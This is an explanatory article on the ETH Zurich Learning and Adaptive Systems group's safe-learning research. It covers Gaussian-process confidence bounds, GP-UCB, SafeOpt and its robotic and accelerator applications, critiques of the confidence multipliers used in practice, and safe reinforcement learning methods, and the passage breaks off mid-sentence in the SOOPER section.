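# Andreas Krause's Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich and its work on safe learning

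## The group and the confidence bounds its methods rely on

The Learning and Adaptive Systems (LAS) group is a machine-learning research group at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Andreas Krause has led it since joining ETH in 2011. The group is best known for its work on safe learning, which develops methods that let a machine improve by trial and error without trying anything harmful while it learns. Krause earned a diploma in computer science and mathematics at the Technical University of Munich in 2004 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, and became an assistant professor at Caltech in 2009. His doctoral thesis dealt with optimal information gathering, according to the ETH Board's *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021), and the safe-learning work grew out of that problem.

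Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause* (2022) describes the group's subject as "principles underpinning reliable data-driven decision making under uncertainty". Besides safe learning, the group's members work on inferring causal structure, learning in games, designing experiments, summarizing large data sets, and choosing the examples that teach a learner fastest.

Information gathering starts from a shortage. Suppose a water company wants to detect contamination and can afford only a few sensors. A sensor at junction P would cover ten junctions of the network, and one at junction Q would cover eight, five of which P covers too. On its own, Q adds eight junctions. Once P is in place it adds three. Mathematicians call this pattern of diminishing returns submodularity: adding an element $x$ to a small set $A$ gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$,

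$$F(A \cup \{x\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{x\}) - F(B).$$

It matters because finding the best set of sensors is often computationally intractable, but repeatedly adding the sensor that helps most at that step provably achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible value. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, proved a guarantee of this kind for sensor placement and tested the method on data that included temperatures from a 54-sensor network at Intel's Berkeley laboratory. They scored a placement by how much it reveals about the locations without sensors. The older rule of measuring wherever uncertainty is greatest tends to place sensors along the walls, where part of the area they could sense lies outside the room.

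In the ETH Board article, Krause uses a drone that learns by experiment to illustrate how questions of information gathering arise in robotics. Unlike a thermometer, the drone may crash while it gathers data. At the start nobody knows exactly what will make it crash, so it has to behave cautiously. As data come in, it can perform better without danger. This requires a model that gives both a prediction and a reliable error bar for settings nobody has tried.

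### Gaussian processes

Write $f(x)$ for the unknown performance of a setting $x$. Each trial returns $y = f(x)$ plus noise. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that gives, for each input, a predicted value $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. What ties the inputs together is the kernel $k(x, x')$, which says how strongly the GP expects the values at two inputs to be related. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, is

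$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades. With $\ell = 0.2$, two settings 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.61, and two settings 0.6 apart have almost none. The Matérn family of kernels has an additional parameter $\nu$ for smoothness and allows rougher functions when $\nu$ is small.

After $t$ trials, and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its variance follow from two formulas:

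$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the measured values, $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds those between the tried settings and $x$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose a single measurement gives $y = 1$, with noise variance 0.01 and $k(x,x) = 1$. At a nearby setting whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.9, the prediction is 0.89 and $\sigma$ drops from 1 to 0.44. At a distant setting with kernel value 0.1, the prediction is 0.10 and $\sigma$ stays above 0.99.

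The measured values do not appear in the second formula, so, as Krause and colleagues point out, one can plan a whole sensor layout before taking a reading. The same property is a concern for safety, because surprising measurements will not widen the error bars as long as the kernel stays fixed. A badly chosen kernel can therefore leave the GP with narrow error bars around wrong predictions. In the same paper, they also warn that a common simplification, a kernel that depends only on the distance between two points, often fails badly on real sensor data.

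The variance also determines how much a measurement teaches. The information gain of a set of measurements is the reduction in uncertainty about $f$ that they bring, and for a GP it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t} \log\!\left(1 + \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\sigma_n^2\right).$$

If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, measuring the same setting three times yields 0.35, then 0.20, then 0.14 units of information, another example of submodularity. The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the most information that any $T$ measurements can reveal. It grows like $d \log T$ for linear functions of $d$ variables, like $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel, and much faster, like a power of $T$, for Matérn kernels. In his lecture slides *Bayesian optimization and Gaussian process bandits*, Krause interprets a slowly growing $\gamma_T$ as a sign that the function is easy to learn, because after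 a while there is little left to find out.

### How wide the interval has to be

The confidence interval is the range $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$, which should contain the true value with high probability. Whether it does depends on the confidence multiplier $\beta$. Two standard deviations are enough for one setting at one moment, because a Gaussian variable falls outside that range less than 5% of the time. But an algorithm that chooses among a thousand settings for a thousand rounds uses a million intervals, and all of them have to hold at once.

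Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, worked out how large $\beta$ must then be. Krause is one of the four authors, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2010. If $f$ really is a random draw from the GP, and there are $|D|$ settings to choose from, it is enough to add up the failure probabilities of all the intervals, which gives

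$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\log\!\left(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/(6\delta)\right)}$$

for an overall failure probability of at most $\delta$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the square of this number.) With a thousand settings and $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier starts at 4.4 and reaches 6.9 by round 1,000.

A robot's performance curve is not actually drawn from a GP, so the paper's other analysis treats $f$ as fixed but unknown and assumes only that it is not too complex. It measures complexity with a norm defined by the kernel. A function built as a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$, has squared norm $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The resulting space of functions is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and the RKHS norm bound $B$ is an assumed upper limit on the norm of $f$. For example, if two settings have a kernel value of 0.9 between them, a function equal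 to 1 at both has a norm of at least 1.03, while a function equal to 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.5. Assuming $B = 2$ therefore rules out the second function.

Under this assumption, and with bounded noise, the multiplier becomes

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)}.$$

The formula is very cautious. With $B = 1$, $\gamma_t = 5$, $t = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it gives an error bar of about 700 standard deviations on each side, which is too wide to be of practical use. Neither this result nor the one for random draws is a special case of the other, because a function drawn from a GP almost surely has infinite RKHS norm whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

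Srinivas and colleagues remark that someone who does not know $B$ can guess a value and double it when the guess proves too small. That works when a mistake only lowers performance, but it does not obviously work for safety, because the harmful trial may already have happened by the time the data show that the guess was too small. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) still describes a concrete bound on the norm as rarely available in practice, and tries to estimate one from samples. This is difficult because the smoothest curve through the data gives only a lower limit on the norm, whereas safety needs an upper one. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which reduces the computation needed for GP bounds in safe control, takes $B$ as given. The width of the interval is an easier problem. In *Optimal uncertainty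 bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derived a tight bound that holds with certainty if the noise stays within known limits, and that keeps the familiar form of a prediction plus or minus a margin.

### GP-UCB

The algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues analyzed with these intervals is GP-UCB, for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. In each round it tries the setting whose interval reaches highest:

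$$x_t = \arg\max_{x}\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

The sum favors settings that are either promising (high $\mu$) or poorly understood (high $\sigma$). Using $\mu$ alone tends to get the search stuck at the first decent local maximum, while using $\sigma$ alone would map the whole function, including the parts that are plainly bad. A setting is no longer considered once its upper bound falls below the best lower bound elsewhere.

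The measure of success is regret, the performance lost by not knowing the best setting $x^*$ from the start. The loss in round $t$ is $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and the cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum of these losses over $T$ rounds. If $R_T/T$ goes to zero, the algorithm's average performance approaches the optimum $f(x^*)$.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Suppose all the intervals hold. Then $f(x^*)$ is no higher than its own upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the setting that GP-UCB picked. The true value of that setting lies somewhere in its interval, so the loss cannot exceed the interval's full width, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. A round can therefore be costly only if $\sigma$ was large where the algorithm measured, and measuring where $\sigma$ is large yields a lot of information. But $\gamma_T$ caps the total information there is to gain. Adding up the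 squared losses gives

$$R_T \le \beta_T\sqrt{C_1\, T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = 8/\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2}).$$

The regret bound grows with information gain because each large mistake must yield information about the function, so few such mistakes are possible when there is little to learn. When $f$ is a fixed function with bounded norm, $\beta_T$ also contains $\gamma_T$, so $\gamma_T$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ for the bound to show that average regret goes to zero.

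Later analysis has improved the bound without changing the algorithm. For $f$ drawn from a GP, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. With $\nu = 3$ and two variables, the exponent of $T$ falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The Matérn result requires $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$, which demands more smoothness as the number of variables $d$ grows. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) replaces this condition with $\nu > 2$.

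The original experiments were modest. On random functions over 1,000 points, the theoretical multiplier was competitive, but Srinivas and colleagues got better results by dividing its square by five, which reduces the range of 4.4 to 6.9 to roughly 2 to 3. They then searched for the warmest spot among 46 temperature sensors at the Intel laboratory and the most congested point among 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway. GP-UCB did at least as well as the established heuristics and differed from them mainly in having a proof. On the temperature data it was matched by expected improvement, which scores a setting by how far it should beat the best so far. Both searches replayed recorded data and used a kernel estimated from an earlier part of the same recordings, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs when the kernel is wrong.

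### Optimism and pessimism

GP-UCB is optimistic by design, which is a problem when some settings are dangerous. For example, let $\beta = 2$, and call a setting safe if its true value is at least 0.

| Setting | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

GP-UCB tries B because its upper bound, 1.5, is higher than A's, 1.2. This is sensible for learning, because B may be the better setting, and if it is not, one trial will probably show it. But B's value could be as low as −0.1, so B is not certified safe. Regret treats a bad trial as a loss that later rounds can average out, but later rounds cannot undo a drone crash. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, which introduced the group's SafeOpt algorithm, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) object that GP-UCB does not restrict what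 it samples. A safety test has to be pessimistic and use the lower bound, which admits A and excludes B.

The pessimistic test may exclude setting B only temporarily. If B's prediction stays at 0.7, it passes once $\sigma$ falls to 0.35, and measurements at related settings can lower $\sigma$ that far without anyone trying B. The other way to establish safety uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the function's value can change per unit of distance. If A's value is at least 0.8 and $L = 2$, every setting within a distance of 0.4 from A must be safe. For the squared exponential kernel, a norm bound $B$ already implies such a constant, $L = B/\ell$, so an error in $B$ would also affect this test.

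Whether B passes also depends on the multiplier $\beta$. At $\beta = 1.5$, B's lower bound is 0.1, so it passes. Above $\beta = 10$ even A fails, and the formula for functions of bounded norm gave a $\beta$ of about 700. If someone picks a smaller value to get a usable set of safe settings, the proof for the larger value no longer applies.

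## SafeOpt: tuning a system without trying unsafe settings

SafeOpt turns the pessimistic test into a complete search procedure. Sui and Burdick at Caltech developed it with Gotovos and Krause at ETH. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant $L$, a safety threshold $h$ and a safe seed, meaning at least one setting already known to be safe. Without a seed, the first trial could be unsafe. The aim is to find the setting with the highest value $f(x)$ without ever trying one whose value is below $h$.

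Write $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ for the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval in round $t$. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower ends never fall and the upper ends never rise. From these bounds it computes the safe set,

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings. This is the Lipschitz test from the previous section, applied from every setting that is already safe.

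SafeOpt chooses each trial from two kinds of setting in the safe set. A possible maximizer is a setting whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set, so it could still be the best. A possible expander is a setting $x$ where a good result could certify as safe at least one setting $x'$ outside the safe set, which requires $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. SafeOpt measures whichever of these settings has the widest interval.

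### One round by hand

This example has eleven settings, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with $h = 0$, $L = 2$ and $\beta = 2$. The seed is 0.2. Measuring it gives $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, so its interval runs from 0.6 to 1.2. Because $L = 2$, the lower bound of 0.6 guarantees safety within a distance of 0.3, so the safe set is now 0.0 to 0.5.

Setting 0.5 is farthest from the measured setting and has the widest interval. It is also a possible expander, because a value as low as 0.2 there would certify 0.6 as safe. SafeOpt therefore measures 0.5 and gets $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.15$. The new lower bound, 0.5, covers a distance of 0.25, so the safe set grows to 0.7 but does not yet include 0.8. Setting 0.5 also remains a possible maximizer, because its upper bound of 1.1 exceeds the seed's lower bound of 0.6.

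The safe set can stop growing before it includes every setting. Suppose the true value at the edge of the safe set is 0.1. Even a perfect measurement there guarantees only that the value one step further on is at least −0.1, so SafeOpt doesn't try the next setting, even if it is safe.

### The theorem

The theorem therefore does not promise the best setting overall. A learner that can determine $f$ only to within an error of $\varepsilon$ can start from the seed $S_0$, add every setting $x$ for which some safe $x'$ satisfies $f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h$, and repeat from the larger set until nothing more can be added. The resulting set is $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, and the highest value of $f$ on it is $f^*_\varepsilon$. No learner with this knowledge can certify any setting outside $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ as safe, so $f^*_\varepsilon$ is the fair standard of comparison.

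Sui and colleagues assume that $f$ respects the Lipschitz constant and the RKHS norm bound, that the noise is bounded, and that the seed really is safe. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run, every setting that SafeOpt tries has a value of at least $h$, and after $t^*$ rounds the setting with the best lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*_\varepsilon$. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

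$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

with the same constant $C_1$ as in the regret bound for GP-UCB. The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage the possible maximizers and expanders can only drop out, and measuring the most uncertain of them keeps shrinking the widest interval. Once that interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the safe set grows or there is nothing left to certify at that accuracy. Each stage adds at least one setting, which is why the size of the reachable set appears in the bound.

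The bound is useless for predicting running time. With eleven reachable settings, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives about 42,000 measurements, even with $\beta$ fixed at 2 and $\gamma$ at 5. It matters because it shows that the search cannot stall while a setting worth certifying remains.

### The 2015 tests

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that match the theory's assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50-by-50 grid and ran the algorithms on each from 100 safe seeds, for 100 rounds. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with SafeUCB, a simple variant that picks the highest upper bound within the safe set. GP-UCB found higher values because it could sample anywhere, but a number of its samples were unsafe. SafeOpt and SafeUCB very rarely sampled below the threshold, and SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum on average.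 SafeUCB sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, even when a better region lay beyond them.

The other two tests replayed recorded data. One used MovieLens-100k, which holds ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A film counted as unsafe for a user who had rated it below the overall mean. For one user, SafeOpt started from the seed *Return of the Jedi* and went on to recommend *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Across all users, SafeOpt did recommend unsafe films, but very rarely.

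The medical data came from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to find the configuration that produced the strongest leg-muscle response without trying any that produced a weak one, since bad configurations are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely, while GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeUCB did about as well as SafeOpt here, so the test is stronger evidence for staying inside a safe set than for SafeOpt's way of choosing trials. The researchers had also fitted the kernel to recorded data of this kind, which would not be available for a first experiment on a new patient.

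### Drones and a particle accelerator

The first real robot tuned with SafeOpt was a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig (a roboticist at the University of Toronto) and Krause tuned the two gains that decide how hard the drone corrects its position and how strongly it damps its speed. The search covered 10,000 combinations, including some certain to cause a crash. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a controller counted as unsafe if it performed much worse than the sluggish initial one. After 30 flights SafeOpt had found a fast, smooth controller without trying an unsafe one. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses a GP to choose trials but has no safety test, would have started with an unstable controller, because the model's predictions were most uncertain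 there.

They dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they considered one tuning parameter too many, and certified a setting as safe whenever the GP's own lower bound cleared the threshold. This keeps the safety proof but loses the proof that the search reaches every setting it could. They also set $\beta = 2$, which is the subject of the main objection to SafeOpt, discussed below.

A controller can perform well and still be unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extended SafeOpt to handle several constraints, each with its own GP. When the only constraint was on tracking error, the search moved toward increasingly aggressive controllers, which amplified sensor noise, and the drone eventually crashed badly. Adding a second constraint, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, kept the search from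 reaching those controllers. No statistical guarantee could have prevented the crash without that constraint, because such guarantees cover only the constraints that have been specified.

In the same paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues had the drone fly a circle with a one-metre radius, starting at 1 metre per second. They added speed as an input to the GP so that it could use data from slow flights to make predictions about higher speeds. This let them raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second without violating any constraints.

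A grid works for two gains, but with ten values for each of 40 parameters it would have $10^{40}$ points. In 2019 Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues avoided such a grid by searching along one line at a time, in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. They pick a line through the current best setting, run SafeOpt along it, move to the best point on it and repeat in a new direction. They used this method to raise the beam intensity of SwissFEL, the X-ray laser at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, tuning up to 40 parameters under safety constraints. In 2022 Kirschner and colleagues reported further experiments at SwissFEL and at the institute's proton accelerator, with up to 16 parameters and more than 200 constraints. That version also limited how far a parameter could move between trials.

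### Exploring less, and exploring farther

By 2021 SafeOpt had at least eight descendants, which *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists. One of them, GoOSE, aims to avoid the trials SafeOpt wastes by exploring the edge of the safe set even when the best setting plainly lies in the middle. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause let an ordinary, unsafe algorithm such as GP-UCB propose the next trial. GoOSE allows the proposal if it is certified safe. Otherwise it measures safe settings that could help certify the proposal, and if no such measurement can settle the matter to the required accuracy, it rejects the proposal and asks for another. In a simulation of a Mars rover that had to find a path without climbing steep slopes, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as the group's earlier method to find a first safe path. For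 this test, GoOSE used a multiplier of 3 instead of the one in its proof.

The group used GoOSE as the basis for its work on industrial motion systems with Alisa Rupenyan and John Lygeros, control researchers at ETH. In *Safe and Efficient Model-Free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), König, Turchetta and colleagues made GoOSE fast enough to retune the controller of a rotating drive when operating conditions change. In simulation it broke constraints less often than ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization and reached the same optimum as an exhaustive grid search. They then ran it on the physical drive. König, Rupenyan, Krause and others later extended the method to handle noise that varies between settings, and tested it on a precision positioning system used in the semiconductor industry.

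SafeOpt also cannot cross between safe regions separated by unsafe settings, so it stays in the one that contains the seed. *GoSafe* (2021) can reach other safe regions because it monitors each experiment as it runs. It tries a controller not yet known to be safe, and switches to a backup policy if the system is about to leave the states from which a backup is known to work. Learning those backups meant exploring every combination of starting state and controller, which is feasible only for very simple systems. *GoSafeOpt* (2022), by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, avoids most of this exploration by recording every state that a safe controller passes through as one from which that controller can serve as a backup. This requires that the system's future depend only on its current state, that the system move a limited distance between sensor readings, and that safety be judged at each moment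 rather than as a total over time.

In 20 simulated runs with a seven-jointed robot arm, SafeOpt failed to improve on its initial controller in 200 trials, because a better one lay in a separate region. GoSafeOpt found that region, and 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. On the physical arm, which had to follow a path around a wall, GoSafeOpt completed three runs of 50 trials without a violation. In at least one trial, the backup took over as the arm approached the wall.

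### The objection: the intervals used are not the ones in the proof

All these guarantees depend on the confidence multiplier, and the 2015 paper reuses the very cautious formula for functions of bounded norm. Even at round 10, with $B = 1$, $\gamma_t = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that formula gives a multiplier of about 383. In the worked round above, this would put the lower bound at the seed near −57, and SafeOpt would need to measure the seed thousands of times before it could try another setting.

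Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as $\beta = 2$ for the quadrotor, 3 for GoSafe and 4 in work by Sukhija and colleagues. They infer that the original 2015 experiments did so too. The safety theorem covers none of these choices. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged the shortcut and noted that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If the GP is exactly right and a trial sits at the edge of what $\beta = 2$ allows, it is unsafe about 2.3% of the time, so thirty independent trials of this kind would include at least one failure about half the time. Most trials lie well inside that limit, which helps explain why the drone did not crash.

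To measure the damage, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 rounds per run. All figures in the table are percentages, and "final performance" is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum that the algorithm covered.

| Algorithm | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
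|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.859 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 90.90 |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with $\beta = 2$ broke the constraint, as did 1,338 with the wrong norm bound. The averages across functions are much lower, and the one for the wrong norm bound is below the 1% failure rate that the setup allowed. But the theorem's limit applies to each function separately, and someone tuning a machine has only one function and can't know beforehand whether its failure rate is high.

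These percentages come from synthetic functions and do not carry over to drones or lasers, but the argument about tuning still applies. An engineer who can tolerate a few crashes may try several values of the multiplier $\beta$ and keep one that works. SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one crash is too many, so $\beta$ has to be right before the first trial.

### The replies

Part of the problem was simply a loose formula. Fiedler and colleagues point to a bound that follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. It amounts to

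$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2 I_t + 2\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise and $I_t$ is the information gained from the measurements actually taken. With $B = 1$, $I_t = 5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $R = \sigma_n$, the multiplier is 4.8 instead of 383, not far from the rules of thumb. The table's "valid formula" rows use this bound. It removes the violations when $B$ is correct, but almost a third of the runs then never get started.

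That leaves $B$ itself. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterizing the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge into a number. Their own algorithm, LoSBO (for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), does without it. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies every $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. In the worked round, a reading of 0.92 at setting 0.2 with $E = 0.1$ would certify everything up to 0.6, whatever the GP predicts. The GP still chooses where to measure, but a bad kernel or a small $\beta$ can no longer make a trial unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety is certain and not just probable.

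LoSBO did best in these tests, but it has not been proven to find the best reachable setting. It also relies entirely on $L$, the constant that the quadrotor researchers had dropped as too hard to specify. An engineer can reason about $L$, a limit on how fast performance can change, more easily than about an RKHS norm. But the trials needed to estimate $L$ from data must already be safe, and in the tests the researchers computed it from the true function.

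An algorithm can also learn $B$ during the search. *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safe algorithm that estimates the norm from its measurements and gives a statistical guarantee for the estimate. Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm, so such a guarantee needs some assumption about which functions are typical.

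The group's own response is to learn the GP's prior from related tasks. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, König, Rupenyan and Krause, 2022) uses data from earlier tuning jobs to choose a prior whose intervals are as narrow as possible while still containing the values observed in those jobs. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, these priors made safe optimization faster without making it less safe. The method suits a factory that tunes many similar machines, because it already has data from the earlier ones. The first machine of its kind has no such data, and a new machine that differs from the old ones in an important way could still get intervals that are too narrow.

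Other work by the group drops the assumption that measurement errors are harmless noise. In 2020 Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett gave a version of GP-UCB that tolerates an adversary who tampers with the measurements, as long as the total tampering is limited. Their guarantee covers regret but not the safety of individual trials.

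## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning

SafeOpt can next try any setting it has certified as safe, regardless of what it tried before. A moving robot has less freedom, because each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. A Mars rover, for example, can only drive to places connected to its current position. A crater with a flat floor may be safe to stand in, but a rover that drives in will never get out if the walls are too steep to climb.

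In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. Researchers model this problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy specifies an action for each state, and the usual aim is to find the one with the highest expected total reward.

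A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c$ for each step and a budget $\bar c$ for the expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \eta^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \eta^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \bar c$$

The discount factor $\eta$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Some methods instead use a fixed number of steps and no discount. For a delivery robot, the reward might be progress toward the destination and the cost might be 1 per collision. Because the two totals are separate, extra progress cannot offset extra collisions. Ordinary CMDP algorithms meet the budget only once they have finished learning, whereas safe exploration requires every policy tried during learning to meet it.

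### From safe states to safe policies

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses traps, such as a crater that a machine can enter but not leave. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, admits a new state only if the state is certified safe from the data, the machine can reach it in one step from the states already admitted, and the machine can return to those states by a route of any length that passes only through safe states.

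SafeMDP needs a finite set of states, such as the cells of a map. It also uses GPs, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann replaced the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026). Updating this average takes the same short time regardless of the number of measurements. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe states as a GP-based one, without a safety violation.

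Most machines have continuous states, which include speed as well as position. For such machines, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used a Lyapunov function in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). This tool from control theory assigns each state a number resembling energy. If every step lowers that number, the system settles at its target, as a pendulum with friction comes to rest. The states from which this happens form the region of attraction. The method starts with a policy whose certified region is small, collects data only where the system cannot leave that region, and uses the data to find a policy with a larger certified region.

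The guarantee is strong, but the method is hard to use on a real machine. Wendl, As and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step and on dividing the states into a grid. With six state variables and 100 values for each, that grid would have $10^{12}$ points.

Model predictive control avoids the grid. It plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In 2018, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined it with a backup policy that can take over and keep the system safe. Manish Prajapat later led work in the group that ensured the system can always return to a safe state. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) credits the 2018 approach with safety during learning, but notes that it does not guarantee finding the best policy and takes a lot of computation to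 run in real time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta and colleagues instead used an automatic teacher that rescues a learner when it gets into danger. The teacher uses its experience with earlier learners to decide when to use each kind of rescue.

By 2022 the group was also using neural networks. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, by As, Usmanova, Curi and Krause, introduced a method that learns a world model, a simulator built from data, and estimates the model's uncertainty. The method scaled to much larger problems than the GP methods but, unlike them, did not guarantee safety during learning.

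### ActSafe

ActSafe learns the function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and action, and keeps every version of $f$ that fits inside the confidence intervals. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst of these versions. To expand the set of safe policies, ActSafe applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz test to whole policies. A new policy enters the set if the pessimistic cost of a policy already there, plus a distance that limits how much the cost can differ between the two, stays within the budget. With a budget of 10 and a pessimistic cost of 7, the new policy can be at a distance of at most 3.

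Learning has two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs the safe policy expected to pass through the states its model is most uncertain about. This enlarges the safe set, much as measuring possible expanders does in SafeOpt. ActSafe then maximizes the task's reward. For GP models, As and colleagues proved that this method is safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. They believe this was the first such result for model-based learning with continuous states and actions.

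Their version for camera images uses neural networks. They report that it leads to significantly fewer violations than other methods, which is weaker than claiming it leads to none. In the two-stage design, a robot may also do its job arbitrarily badly during the first stage.

### SOOPER: handing over in time

Wendl and colleagues presented SOOPER at ICLR in 2026. It starts from a prior policy that is safe but mediocre, such as one that drives slowly and keeps well away from obstacles. The prior might come from recorded data or a simulator. A new policy then controls the machine for as long as the prior could still take over without exceeding the safety budget.

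Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

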